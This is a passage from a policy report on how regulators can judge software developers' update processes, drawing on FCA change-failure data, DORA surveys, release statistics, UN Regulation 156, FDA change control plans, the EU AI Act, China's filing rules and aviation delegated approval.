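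Studying a single firm removes many differences between companies that could confuse the comparison. But a firm that matures over 12 years also gains experience and buys better tools, and these effects are hard to separate with only 30 products. Fewer defects also doesn't necessarily mean less harm, because a process might remove hundreds of small errors but miss the one mistaken assumption that leads to an injury.

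In 2021, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published a review called *Implementing technology change*. The FCA asked 23 banks, insurers and other firms for figures on the changes they had made to their live systems in 2019. Four more firms provided their full logs of changes and incidents. The analysis covered over a million changes, an average of 35,000 per firm.

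About 1.6% of the changes caused an incident. The FCA defines incidents broadly, including failed components that have not yet affected any service. The number of incidents is less certain, because the main text gives just over 13,767 and an annex gives nearly 20,000. With a million changes, those totals would give rates of 1.4% and 2%. The four extra firms may account for part of the difference.

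The FCA gave each firm a performance score based on how many incidents its changes caused, how severe they were, how long they lasted and whether customers noticed. It grouped the firms by score and looked for what the better ones had in common. They tended to:

- make smaller and more frequent releases;
- have less old technology;
- manage risk continuously as part of daily work;
- have had the same governance arrangements in place for more than a year.

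These findings support the idea that an organisation's way of working affects its failures, but they don't show which practice is responsible. The FCA also found that firms that released updates frequently had less old technology. Frequent releases may therefore reduce failures, or they may be easier to make on modern systems, which fail less anyway.

The sample of firms is also small. The FCA had about a million observations of how often changes fail, but only 23 firms from which to learn what kind of firm fails less. With 23 firms, a correlation has to exceed about 0.41 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so the review could easily miss a real but moderate effect. It could also find effects that don't exist, since about one in twenty irrelevant characteristics will pass the test by chance. Firms that described more of their work as DevOps, in which the same people build and run software,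 had slightly more failures, but the FCA rightly drew no firm conclusion from this because the sample was small.

Its findings on approval committees are less favourable to process review. Firms usually sent "major" changes to a change advisory board, a committee that assesses and authorises changes. Of nearly 68,000 major changes, 3.8% caused an incident, more than twice the overall rate. The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. An auditor who checked only that each firm had a board that met would have learned little about whether the board stopped bad changes.

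The boards may still be useful. Major changes are complex, so they would probably fail more often under any system, and engineers may improve a proposal before the meeting because they expect hard questions. A fair test would compare similar changes with and without a board. DORA reported in 2019 that heavyweight approval processes harm performance, which also counts against adding committees. A regulator, however, would care more about failures than about lost speed.

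Many important changes also happen outside the company. Third-party teams did over 30% of the development work in the FCA's sample, yet most of the firms did not track third parties' changes. A developer's release record may look excellent because it omits supplier updates that broke the service.

### AI-assisted development and release stability

The way developers write software is changing quickly. In DORA's 2024 survey, greater use of AI was associated with lower throughput and lower stability. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, conducted in June and July, AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with less stable releases.

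DORA's estimate comes from a statistical comparison of survey respondents. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) quotes the finding that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report more instability. The survey wasn't an experiment, and people reported their own AI use and results, so it can't establish how much of the difference AI caused. The result is still a reason not to assume that faster development is equally safe.

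Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that the problem is to be expected while a technology matures, because teams under pressure improve their speed first and their stability later. That is plausible, but the data so far show only the improvement in speed.

*Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes AI as amplifying what a team already does well or badly. If this is right, AI widens the gap between good and bad teams. Its average effect is then a poor guide to its effect on any particular developer, and examining the developer's process becomes more worthwhile.

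DORA's later report on the return on AI investment, whose findings Google publicised in June 2026, describes a temporary dip in productivity after teams adopt AI. According to the Japanese trade press article *「生成AIは失敗だった?」 コーディング/開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (@IT, 2026), one cause is that people need extra time to check the larger volume of code. Testing and change approval can then become bottlenecks. A company's written procedures may stay the same while each reviewer has twice as much code to read, so a regulator could usefully ask how much reviewing capacity has grown since the company adopted AI tools, and treat older release figures with some suspicion.

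### What a clean record can prove

Even an honest and well-defined record has statistical limits. Suppose that a developer has made *n* releases without a harmful failure, and that each release independently has the same chance *p* of failing. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

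(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an organisation has shipped n updates without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean releases, the bound is about 1%. The true rate could be far lower, but the record alone can't show that. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

A failure rate of 1% might be tolerable for a cosmetic fault but terrible for a fatal one. A developer would need about 300 releases without a given kind of harm to show that its rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000. At 26 releases a year, the first would take more than 11 years and the second more than 1,150.

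Comparing two companies is also slow. Suppose that one has a failure rate of 2% and the other 4%, and a regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of releases it needs from each company is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% level and the 80% chance. A developer shipping every two weeks would need almost 44 years to produce 1,140 releases. The average firm in the FCA's review would produce as many changes in 12 days, although many of them would affect largely unrelated systems.

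Shorter records are weak evidence of a developer's ability to ship safe updates. A developer with a 2% failure rate has a 59% chance of getting through a year of 26 releases without a failure, while one with a 4% rate has a 35% chance. If a regulator gave lighter review only to developers with a clean year, about a third of those with the 4% rate would qualify and about two-fifths of those with the 2% rate would not.

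When harm is rare, comparing companies' rates of harm is practically impossible. By the same formula, distinguishing a rate of one in 10,000 from two in 10,000 would take about 235,000 releases per company. A regulator could pool the records of a whole industry, and 1,000 developers shipping every two weeks would produce 26,000 releases a year. The regulator could then learn whether companies with a certain practice cause less harm as a group, but not whether a particular company is safe.

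The number of releases limits what anyone can infer about a developer's next release, even if many patients use each one. If 10,000 people use a new version for a month, the developer learns a great deal about that version, and having so many users helps it find faults after release. But a programming error would be in all 10,000 copies, so the month is only one observation of how well the developer avoids such errors.

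The assumption that all releases carry the same risk also favours the developer. Suppose a developer ships 290 small interface changes and ten changes to an alarm, and none causes harm. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of harm across all 300 releases. For the alarm changes alone, the bound is about 26%, using the exact formula because 3/*n* is less accurate for so few releases. A regulator deciding whether to trust the developer with alarm changes should use the 26% figure.

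Minor faults give a larger sample, but they help to predict severe harm only if the same weaknesses cause both. The FCA found that changes were the root cause of 7.4% of incidents that customers noticed, but 24% of incidents that firms classed as highly severe. Someone who counted only the incidents that customers noticed would therefore have underestimated how much changes contribute to highly severe ones.

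For rare and severe harm, a regulator can't rely on a clean record. It has to examine why the developer's safeguards should work against that harm, and test the product where it can. A bad record is more informative than a good one. For example, three dangerous releases out of 26 would be hard to explain as bad luck if the true rate were one in 10,000.

### How good numbers can mislead

A developer can lower its change failure rate without making users any safer. If it makes 26 large releases a year and one fails, the rate is 3.8%. If it splits the same work into 260 small releases and the same fault gets through, the rate falls to 0.38%, but users still suffer one failure. Smaller releases may well prevent some failures, and they make the cause of a failure easier to find. To see whether they have prevented any, a regulator should look at failures per year or per user as well as failures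 per release.

Companies also disagree about what counts as a failure. DORA counts deployments that need immediate intervention, while the FCA counts any unplanned interruption or loss of quality. Under DORA's definition, an update that makes a scan-reading program miss tumours counts as a success until somebody notices the fault. A failure rate based on immediate interventions may therefore leave out some of the most dangerous faults in medical software.

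A similar problem affects urgent repairs. The FCA found that 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, a slightly lower rate than for other changes, even though staff make them in a hurry and often skip some checks. It suggested that firms may be more careful with emergency changes, but also that an incident was often already open when staff made the change. If the change fails, the firm may record the failure under the existing incident, which makes the change look successful.

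Once a number affects how a regulator treats a company, staff have a reason to improve the number itself. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy. Rolling back a faulty update quickly protects users, but if a regulator counts rollbacks against the company, an engineer may hesitate and try to patch the fault in place. If it counts open complaints, staff may close them early. Even an honest company will put more effort into whatever the regulator counts and less into things that are harder to count.

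A regulator can reduce this effect by pairing measures that are hard to manipulate at the same time. For example, it could track both the number of rollbacks and the time users spend on a faulty version, since delaying a rollback increases that time. It could also collect some numbers only for its own understanding, without rewarding companies for them, although companies may not believe that these numbers will stay unrewarded.

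Finally, a good record on one kind of product may not carry over to another. A company that has shipped a reliable step counter for ten years has shown that it can test code and respond to complaints, but not that it can choose the right patients for a study of irregular heartbeats. Hardly any of its clinical judgement would carry over, though almost all of its skill in version control would. A regulator could give credit for general practices and ask for fresh evidence on the rest, which is roughly how FDA meant to divide the work between an appraisal and a streamlined review.

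### How to check what a company reports

The cheapest check is self-attestation, in which a company signs a statement that it follows certain practices. The US government tried this with its software suppliers. In a 2022 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to obtain such statements about secure development, according to *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, developed a common form so that suppliers would not have to answer different questions from every agency.

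The requirement lasted until January 2026, when OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) rescinded the 2022 memorandum and a companion to it. The Trump administration had already withdrawn a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). OMB called the old processes "unproven and burdensome" and said they put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs, and ignored insecure hardware.

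Each agency now decides for itself how to check a supplier. It may still use the form, and it may also require the supplier to provide, on request, a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program. Morrison Foerster expects this change to create more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026). A supplier with ten federal customers might face ten sets of questions about the same development process.

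OMB gave no data on whether suppliers that signed the form had more secure software, so the rescission shows that officials lost faith in the requirement, not that a test had refuted it. "Unproven" still seems fair, because a standard government-wide process had existed only since 2024, which left little time to measure its effect on anything as rare as a serious breach.

Self-attestation has a more basic weakness, which is that careless companies sign too. Suppose that 80% of suppliers are careful, and that 99% of the careful ones and 95% of the careless ones sign. By Bayes' rule, which combines what one believed before with new evidence, the chance that a supplier who signs is careful comes to:

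(0.80 × 0.99) / (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 81%

The signature has raised the regulator's confidence by less than one percentage point. An inspection that 90% of careful suppliers and 30% of careless ones pass would raise it to 92%. These percentages are invented, but any check that nearly everyone passes adds little confidence. A signature also makes someone at the company responsible for the claim, and a false statement can have legal consequences, which may persuade some careless suppliers to improve or to stay away.

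Companies can also misjudge themselves in good faith. Most firms that answered an FCA questionnaire in 2018 and 2019 reported mature change management. Yet in 2019, firms reported nearly 1,000 material incidents to the FCA and attributed 17% of them to changes. Both reports could be accurate, because even a mature firm that makes 35,000 changes a year will have some incidents. But together they suggest that a regulator should ask for incident figures as well as the firm's opinion.

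In a document audit, an outsider reads the company's procedures and a sample of its records. Sampling is much more informative here than it is for rare harm, because a developer makes many small changes for every release and should leave a record of each. If 300 randomly chosen change records all show the required test and approval, the auditor can infer from the rule of three that fewer than about 1% of changes lack them. An auditor can do this in a few days. The audit shows that staff follow the procedure, or at least that they complete the records, but not that the tests were any good.

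A site visit is a better way to find that out. During the visits for the Pre-Cert pilot, FDA met people from software engineering, clinical affairs, customer service, human resources and other departments. An appraiser can ask an engineer to explain the last faulty release, then ask customer service how users experienced it. If the two accounts don't match, the company may have a problem that wouldn't appear in either department's records. But visits are expensive, and a company can prepare for them.

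The FDA tried to reduce the burden of site visits by having companies send evidence and identify their key performance indicators beforehand. In 2020 this seemed to the agency a viable alternative to several days on site, but it later found that visits allowed a more in-depth review. Using both seems sensible, with the numbers checked remotely and a shorter visit to ask about anything still unexplained.

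A continuous data feed would send figures from the company's systems to the regulator as they arise. FDA explored automated remote access so that it would rely less on people collecting information by hand. A feed could show that recovery times had doubled since the last visit, and the company could not present only its best months. But all the problems of definition described above would still apply, and the company would still control what its systems record. In 2022, FDA said it still needed to explore how far companies could automate and standardise such measures and make them available in real time.

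A live feed is also limited by the small number of releases. If a developer ships every two weeks and its failure rate doubles from 2% to 4%, it goes from about one failure every two years to about one a year, a change that no dashboard would reveal quickly. The feed would be more useful for frequent events such as crashes, complaints and overdue corrections.

The regulator can check whether a company's feed is complete by comparing it with information the company does not control. In the United States, hospitals and other facilities that use medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries related to a device, while manufacturers and importers must also report certain malfunctions. If a hospital reports a death that is missing from the developer's own figures, the regulator has a specific reason to visit the developer and ask why.

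## Which updates may ship without a new review

Even a regulator that trusts a developer's process will want to review some updates before they ship. The same engineers may follow the same procedures to write a new colour scheme and a new dosing formula, but only an error in the dosing formula can poison a patient. Process review therefore needs a rule for which updates a developer may ship on its own and which need a new review.

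Under UN Regulation 156, a carmaker decides whether each update needs a new review once the update is ready, using a procedure that an authority has audited. Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a device maker and the FDA agree on a list of permitted changes before any of them exists. The EU's AI Act also relies on a list written in advance, but often no outside body has to approve it. China requires carmakers to file their updates with a ministry before release.

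### An audited procedure for vehicle updates

UN Regulation No 156 entered into force on 22 January 2021 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) and covers cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. In slides on the regulation, Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, wrote that its objective was to ensure that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with the type approval. He noted that carmakers planned to add new functions, such as driver assistance, to cars customers had already registered.

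A vehicle maker needs a certificate for its software update management system (SUMS), the set of procedures it follows for every update, and then a type approval for each vehicle type. To get the certificate, it submits documents describing the system and signs a declaration that the procedures are in place. *Software updates*, published by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, explains that RDW or a testing organisation it has designated then audits the system. RDW issues the certificate for at most three years and may change or withdraw it before then. A maker that ships every two weeks would release 78 updates in three years, so the audit has to cover how the maker will handle updates that nobody has designed yet.

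The full text of the regulation, Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, lists the procedures an authority must verify. The maker must be able to identify every software version and the hardware it runs on, find out which other systems depend on the system being updated, and confirm that the update suits the vehicles that will receive it. It must also protect updates against tampering. For the type approval, the authority or testing organisation checks on a real vehicle that the maker has done what its documents describe. The vehicle must, for example, be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails.

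Unlike precertification, this certificate does not earn the maker a lighter review. Every maker within the regulation's scope needs one, and the brakes and steering still have to pass their own tests. The certificate is meant to make the maker's sorting of updates reliable. If it expires, existing type approvals remain valid, so owners don't lose their car's approval because of the maker's paperwork. However, expiry therefore puts little pressure on a maker that has no new models to launch.

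According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, the EU regulation has covered all new types of car, van, lorry, bus and trailer since July 2024. In July 2026 the EU extended it to every new complete vehicle whose maker ships updates after registration that affect approved characteristics. The EU's reason, given in the recitals on EUR-Lex, was that an update to one system can affect how other approved systems work.

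For each update, the maker has to assess and record whether it:

- affects an approved system, or changes any of the parameters used to approve one;
- adds, alters or enables functions that were absent or switched off at type approval, so that the old test results may no longer cover the vehicle;
- affects any other system the vehicle needs for safe operation, or changes what the vehicle can do compared with when its owner registered it.

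If the update affects an approved characteristic, the maker goes back to the authority that granted the approval. The authority can accept that the changed vehicle still complies or ask for a new test report, then confirms, extends or refuses the approval. If the update doesn't affect any approved characteristic, the maker can release it and keep a record. The record must state the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether the maker sought approval and that the update passed its tests.

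### A number that ties software to an approval

A car's approval is of little use if nobody can tell which software it is running, so Regulation 156 uses the RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN). The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to the steering rules in Regulation 79. The maker keeps a register of the software versions that belong to each RXSWIN, with checksums that reveal any alteration. An inspector can read the number through the car's standard diagnostic port and compare the car's software with the register.

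The maker has to change the RXSWIN only when a modification leads to an extended or new type approval. A small correction to the steering software may therefore leave it unchanged, but the register must still show the new version.

Under the original text, makers did not need RXSWINs if they declared their software versions to the authority and updated the declaration with each change. A 2024 proposal would have made the numbers mandatory and let countries stop registering new vehicles without them by 2028, according to *UN R156* (2024) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The World Forum, the UN body that writes these rules, adopted a set of amendments called the 01 series in November 2025. GlobalAutoRegs records 42 votes in favour and none against.

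A working paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* explains that, under the new text, a maker that updates registered vehicles needs an RXSWIN for every regulation it assesses during the update process, except for systems it does not plan to update. The paper also proposes dropping the duty to declare each new software version, because the approvals will already list the versions. This would save some repeated paperwork, but authorities would hear less often about changes that makers consider minor.

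UN amendments take effect unless a blocking minority of countries objects within six months of being notified (European Commission, 2025). An amendment to another regulation from the same November session took effect on 4 June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs), so the 01 series probably took effect at about the same time.

The regulations for individual systems still need updating. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) sets out a package that would add software identification to 13 regulations, including those on braking, steering and lane keeping. It would also let a maker get separate approvals for the software in registered cars and in new ones. One version may no longer suit both groups if the rules or the hardware have changed since the older cars were built. The package was still pending after the responsible working party met in September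 2026.

At a meeting in February 2026, OICA, the international association of carmakers, doubted that it was worth adding RXSWIN provisions to each regulation and warned of circular references to Regulation 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). That is a fair drafting concern, but without an RXSWIN for the brakes, an inspector would have trouble showing that a particular car's braking software is the approved version.

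### A braking update and an entertainment update

Suppose a carmaker has two updates ready for the same model. One changes how the electronic brake controller divides braking force between the front and rear wheels. The other adds a music service to the central screen.

| Step | Braking update | Entertainment update |
|---|---|---|
| Check the target vehicles | The maker confirms that each car has the right brake controller | The maker confirms that each car has the right screen and processor |
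| Look for effects on approved systems | The old brake tests no longer cover the car | The maker finds no effect |
| Go to the authority | The maker applies to extend the braking approval, and the authority may ask for new tests | The maker does not apply |
| Identify the software | The maker assigns a new RXSWIN for braking once it has the extension | The braking RXSWIN stays the same |
| Release the update | The maker tells owners what will change and makes sure the car is parked during installation | The maker tells owners what will change |
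| Keep records | The maker records the assessment, the approval and the test results | The maker records why it needed no approval, and the test results |

The maker follows the same procedure for both updates but submits only the braking update to the authority before release. For the entertainment update, the authority relies on its earlier audit and on later access to the maker's records.

Even the entertainment update could affect something the law regulates, because the central screen may also display warning lights. The update might, for example, shrink a brake warning to make room for album covers. In 2024, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because the lettering on some brake warnings was too small, and it corrected the fault with an over-the-air update. Under Regulation 156, the maker's search for connections between systems is meant to catch such mistakes,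 but this requires someone on the entertainment team to know that the size of a warning light matters.

### When one authority relies on another's audit

The authority that extends the braking approval may not be the one that audited the maker's procedures. In March 2026 Germany reported a case in which different authorities had issued the certificate and the type approval, which made assessment and enforcement harder. Germany proposed requiring the same authority to issue both.

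A British paper in April objected that the certificate covers a manufacturer's whole organisation, so the change would have large consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities, and that no such duty exists for ordinary quality certificates such as ISO 9001. The paper suggested keeping the existing text for now and having the authorities exchange information. Even so, the UK, France, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands jointly submitted a version of the proposal in May, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026). The working group was still reviewing the matter in September.

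Several countries opposed automatic mutual recognition of management system certificates in September 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). Type approvals are much easier to share, because a second authority can repeat a brake test and should get roughly the same result. An audit of procedures depends more on the auditor's judgement. In FDA's pilot, reviewers who had not attended an appraisal similarly struggled to use a summary of it. Having a single authority issue both approvals would avoid the problem, but it would make a large manufacturer more dependent on one national office.

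### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

Congress gave PCCPs an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That section requires the device to be safe and effective even without the planned changes, so a maker cannot get a weak product onto the market by promising to improve it.

FDA set out what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, guidance for AI-enabled software that it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

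- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the maker intends to make, such as retraining the model on images from another type of scanner.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update, including the results a new version must achieve.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, how the protocol controls the risks, and how the changes affect one another and the device as a whole.

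The planned changes should keep the device within its intended use. A vague plan to "improve performance" would not be enough, because FDA could not tell in advance which versions it was allowing. If the maker wants a change outside the plan, or cannot follow the protocol, the ordinary rules apply and it will often have to file a new submission.

Most AI-enabled devices still don't have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,000 entries in late 2024, and roughly half of those had reached the market before Congress created the legal basis for PCCPs. A maker also has to know early which changes it will want and how to test them, which is harder for a new product. The plan adds work to the first submission, so it makes most sense for a maker that expects to retrain often.

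### A worked example with an accuracy floor

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The version FDA cleared has a sensitivity of 94%, which means it finds 94 of every 100 collapsed lungs. The company's PCCP lets it retrain the model on X-rays from additional hospitals, without changing the disease or the intended patients. The protocol requires a test on 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs that the company has never used for training. The company may release the new version only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is at least 90%. A similar minimum limits false alarms.

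A retrained version finds 925 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs. The lower end of the interval is approximately:

0.925 − 1.96 × √(0.925 × 0.075 / 1,000) ≈ 0.909

The new version passes, so the company can release it without waiting for FDA. If the company had tested only 200 X-rays and found the same 92.5%, the lower end would be about 88.9% and the version would fail. The size of the test therefore matters as much as the floor, and FDA can examine both before it authorises the plan.

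The new version passed, but it is slightly worse than the one FDA cleared. Under this plan, sensitivity could fall to just above 90%, and the program would miss almost 1,000 of every 10,000 patients with a collapsed lung instead of 600. FDA may consider this acceptable if the new version works in many more hospitals, but it has to decide that when it sets the floor. A stricter protocol could also require each version to do at least as well as the cleared one.

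The company could also pass by trying often enough. A model whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% has about a 2.5% chance of passing the test. If the company trained 20 such models and each test were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is:

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

In practice the company would probably run all 20 candidate models on the same X-rays, which makes the results less independent but lets the company tune the models to that test. A good protocol therefore limits how many candidates the company may test and how often it may reuse the images.

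Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), FDA still reviews the individual product, but it reviews changes in advance. It examines one device, a list of planned changes to that device, and the test that each new version must pass. A plan for a program that detects collapsed lungs does not cover updates to the same company's program for detecting broken ribs. FDA relies on the company to carry out the protocol honestly, which makes the plan somewhat like process review. But FDA does not evaluate the company as a whole, and the plan covers only changes that the company foresaw.

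### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the law's requirements, before they go on the market. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after sale, it exempts changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. That description must also explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements.

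The exemption by itself covers only systems that continue to learn in use. But the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A planned retraining of a system that does not learn in use therefore seems to fall outside the definition too. Providers would still be wise to describe such changes precisely, since a court or authority may not accept a general remark about future improvements as a plan.

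The exemption resembles the FDA's PCCP, but often no outside body reviews the plan before sale. For many high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It can therefore write the list of planned changes, judge that list adequate and later decide that an update falls within it. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documents afterwards. An independent assessor, called a notified body, reviews the plan before sale mainly when the AI is built into a product that already needs such an assessor.

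The duties do not apply yet, so nobody can say how well this works. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Cars mostly stay under their own type-approval rules, so Regulation 156 will remain more important than Article 43(4) for vehicle updates.

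### China's filing system

China relies less on the maker's private records. In February 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the market regulator tightened the existing system for over-the-air updates in a joint notice on connected vehicles. The maker must file an update with the ministry before release. If the update changes the technical parameters of an approved model, the maker must also make sure the approval covers the changed vehicle. Updates that introduce automated driving need the ministry's permission. The notice also bars makers from using updates to hide defects and avoid a recall.

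A mandatory national standard, GB 44496, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation 156, it requires both a management system at the company and tests of the vehicle.

The two systems differ most for the entertainment update in the earlier example. Under Regulation 156, the maker can decide that the update affects no approved system, record its reasons and release the update. In China, the maker would file with the ministry before any car received the update. An official who noticed that the screen also displays brake warnings could ask about that before the release.

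If 100 models each received an update every two weeks, the ministry would get 2,600 filings a year, or about ten per working day. Officials could check that the forms are complete but could not study the code behind each one. Even an unread filing has some value because it records how the maker described the update before anyone knew whether it would cause problems. A maker that described a braking change as a screen update would find it hard to claim later that it had misunderstood the rules.

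### When the maker classifies its own change

In all these systems, the maker is the first to judge its own update. Aircraft makers with delegated approval also approve some of their own changes.

An authority is much more likely to notice that a carmaker has submitted an update that didn't need review than that it has failed to submit one that did. If the carmaker submits a trivial update, the authority can send it back. If the carmaker wrongly decides that a braking change affects nothing, the authority receives no application and has no particular reason to look. Not submitting an update also saves the carmaker time, so over several years it could drift towards submitting fewer of them without anyone deciding to break the rules.

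Auditors can check a maker's decisions that updates need no approval, because Regulation 156 requires the maker to keep its reasons for them. If an auditor picks 100 of these decisions at random and finds all of them correct, the rate of wrong decisions is probably below about 3%, by the rule of three. At that rate, a maker that ships 26 updates a year for each of ten models could still get seven or eight wrong every year. The auditor would learn more by concentrating on updates that might have needed approval, such as changes to screens that also show warnings, than by sampling mostly updates to music services.

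An advance list limits the maker's judgement but does not eliminate it. In the X-ray example, the company may retrain on images from additional hospitals. A hospital that treats mainly children might count as one of these, or its patients might count as a new group for which FDA has seen no evidence. A good plan prevents this ambiguity by stating the patients' age range.

### Small changes that add up

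Small changes can add up over many ordinary updates, so FDA has makers compare each new version with the last one the agency cleared. Any rule for deciding which updates need review needs a fixed reference point like this. The X-ray plan uses a 90% floor, which stays the same however many versions are released. A limit on the drop from one version to the next would not prevent a slow decline.

Regulation 156 uses fixed points too, since the maker compares the updated vehicle with its state at type approval and at registration. The AI Act refers back to the first conformity assessment. When a maker claims substantial equivalence to an older device with a PCCP, Congress requires it to compare its own device with the version that FDA authorised, not with one changed under the plan. Otherwise, each new device could build on the changes made to the last one since its authorisation.

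Comparing the right versions does not help if the maker tests only the part it changed. Ten small changes can interact in 45 pairs, and in more ways if three or more combine. A change to the brake controller and another to the battery software might each pass their own tests but together lengthen the stopping distance on a cold morning. The maker can guard against this by periodically running the full set of approval tests on the current version, whether or not the latest update seems to need them. In its guidance, FDA similarly asks for the combined effect of all the planned changes, although the maker has to estimate that effect before most of the changes exist.

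When an authority extends an approval, the extended version becomes the new basis for comparison, so a series of reasonable extensions can lead far from the original design. This is less worrying than unreviewed drift because an official has looked at each step. But an official who sees only the latest step may miss how far the product has changed overall, so it would help if every application also showed the total change since the first approval.

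### Changes that nobody listed

Sorting updates by whether they need a new review works best when engineers can trace what each update affects. In a car's conventional software, the music service usually has no connection to the brakes, and an engineer can confirm this by examining the code. But retraining a neural network can change all of its internal values at once. The engineers know which data they added, but they can't tell from the new values which decisions will change.

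The retrained X-ray program shows how a test can miss this. It found 925 of 1,000 collapsed lungs. Suppose 900 of them were X-rayed on fixed machines and 100 on the portable machines that hospitals use at the bedside. The program might have found 846 of the 900, or 94%, but only 79 of the 100. The overall figure would still be well above the floor, but the program would miss about a fifth of the collapsed lungs in patients too ill to leave their beds. Nobody planned to change how the program handles portable X-rays, so a list of planned changes would not mention them.

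The company should set a separate minimum sensitivity for portable machines. But it can only do this for groups it has identified beforehand, and measuring sensitivity accurately in a small group takes a large test. If the true sensitivity is 90%, the result of a test on 100 X-rays could easily vary between 84% and 96% by chance. The company could also compare the old and new versions on the same X-rays and have a radiologist examine every case on which they disagree. This can reveal a pattern that nobody anticipated, but only among the images the company has collected.

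The problem is harder for cars. A retrained driver-assistance system may pass every approval test on a track and still behave differently than it did before at an unmarked junction in the rain. Under Regulation 156, the maker considers whether the update alters a function, and for a retrained network the safest answer is nearly always yes. If makers always gave that answer, most updates to learned driving systems would go back to the authority, and the sorting rule would save little work. Makers could instead answer no whenever the approval tests still passed, but the authority would then be relying on older tests designed for simpler machines.

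An advance list is therefore most convincing for a learned system with one narrow task, a measurable error rate and a large supply of test cases. The X-ray program comes close to this. But users can ask a general-purpose AI model for almost anything, and no test set covers all of it, so laws on frontier AI models need other triggers for a new assessment.

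## When approved companies clear their own changes

Under UN Regulation 156, a carmaker classifies its own updates, but an authority still has to approve those that affect an approved system. Under delegated approval, many aircraft makers decide how significant a change is and then grant the legally required approval themselves. Aviation regulators have worked this way for decades, and investigators have studied one of the failures in unusual detail.

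### Design organisation approval in Europe

In Europe, every change to a certified aircraft design needs approval, however small. A company with a design organisation approval can approve some changes itself. To get this status, a company must show the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that it controls its design work properly, which includes having someone other than the designer check each design against the rules. Under EASA's *21.A.231 Scope*, the status is open to companies that design whole aircraft and to those that only modify or repair them.

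A minor change has "no appreciable effect" on airworthiness or on environmental characteristics such as noise, and every other change is major, according to a summary by the training firm Sofema Aviation Services (2021). The British version of the rule, in the UK CAA's *21.A.263 Privileges*, lets an approved company classify its own changes and approve the minor ones. EASA (2019) treats classifying and approving as separate privileges, and a company needs both for the technical area a change affects. For example, a firm approved only for cabin interiors can't approve a minor change to the autopilot.

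The UK CAA's guidance for light aircraft, *AMC-ELA No 1 to 21.A.263 Privileges*, offers a more practical test. A change is major if the company has to do additional work to show that the aircraft still complies. But the company also judges how much work is needed, so it can overlook an effect that nobody there suspects, just as a carmaker can when sorting its own updates.

In 2019, the EU let approved companies certify some major changes too. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* cites experience with the existing privileges and a wish to reduce administrative burden as reasons. Widening a privilege gradually has an advantage over precertification because the regulator can first see how a company handles easier changes, though that record may not predict how it will handle harder ones.

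### Company staff who act for the FAA

In the United States, company employees can make certification decisions on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a company sets up a unit of its own staff to check its designs against the FAA's rules. During the 737 MAX programme, the FAA relied on the findings of these employees, then called authorized representatives, but Boeing paid and supervised them.

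The ODA programme began in 2005. It was meant to let company staff handle well-understood, low-risk designs while the FAA's engineers concentrated on anything new or critical to safety, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In many cases, company staff came to do more than 90% of the certification work.

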